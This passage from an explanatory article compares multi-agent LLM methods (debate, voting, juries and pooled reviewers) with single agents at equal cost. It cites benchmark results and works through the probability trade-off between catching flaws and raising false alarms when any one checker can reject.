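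Debate did beat voting in at least one study, *MADIAVE* (2025), in which GPT-4o had to infer product attributes that were not stated outright. With ten calls each, debate was right 87.9% of the time and voting 86.7%, compared with 85.7% for a single answer. The gain over voting was larger for household products, at 2.6 points. Debate may help when each agent notices different clues, though the overall gain is small.

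All of these tests asked models to answer questions. Teams help less when the task is judging. *SLMJury* (2026) had small models decide whether answers were correct. The best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The best of ten three-judge juries reached 89.61%, at three times the cost, and no debate beat its strongest member. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the middle score of three LLM judges and found no reliable improvement over the best one on any of its test sets. Kohli found much the same with nine judges.

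These comparisons slightly understate the value of a jury, because a user may not know in advance which judge is best, and a jury protects against choosing a bad one. But anyone with a few dozen graded examples can test the candidates first and then use only the best one, which costs less than running a jury.

### Where extra agents help

The clearest equal-budget result in favour of several agents comes from *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), which used models to check artificial websites built for training other agents. After a single model checked the sites, 70.4% of the tasks on them were feasible, compared with 87.4% after a group of coordinated checkers did so with nearly the same number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). When one checker in the group found a defect, the system then checked the parts that the defect was most likely to affect. Independent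 repeated checks used the most tokens of any method.

This gain is large, and the task is closer to technical review than trivia is. But the system also scheduled repairs, and the figure is for the sites after repair, so part of the gain may come from fixing defects in a better order. A single agent might also be able to follow the same plan.

More runs can also help when the rule for combining them suits the task. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) had models check olympiad proofs repeatedly. A majority vote was hardly better than one check, but when a proof was failed if any check reported an error, performance kept improving with more runs.

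Suppose each of five independent checks has a 30% chance of catching a certain flaw in a proof. A majority of them would catch it only 16% of the time, less often than a single check. Rejecting the proof if any check objects would catch the flaw 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). But if each check also wrongly objects to 5% of sound proofs, this rule would reject 23% of them. Runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so both the 83% and the 23% would be lower in practice.

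Pooling written criticisms works in the same way, and here using different models does help. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 found 71.6% of the planted errors with OpenAIReview, and six models together found 83.3%. This is good evidence that pooling widens coverage, although the comparison uses only one run of GPT-5.5, and repeated runs might have found some of the extra errors. Some models contributed much more than others. Per paper, GPT-5.5 commented on more than six paragraphs that no other model commented on, while Claude Opus 4.7 added fewer than one.

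Reviewers with different methods may complement each other even better. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors and Claude Code found 26.7%. The errors they found overlapped barely more than expected by chance, and together they would have found about 60%. They used different models as well as different methods, so either difference could explain the small overlap.

Pooling comments from several agents also pools their false criticisms. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how many of the pooled comments were wrong, but false alarms were already the main complaint about OpenAIReview with a single model. An LLM that sorted the 283 comments users voted against classed 38.5% of them as false alarms. The 2025 version of *Do Specialist Agents Help Code Verifiers?* reported that four specialist checkers together caught 76% of faulty programs but also flagged half of the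 sound ones. If any one specialist can fail a program, four independent specialists that each flag 16% of sound programs would together flag about half of them (1 − 0.84⁴ ≈ 50%). A team therefore needs a dependable way to discard false criticisms, such as running the code or opening the cited paper, and a single agent can use the same checks.
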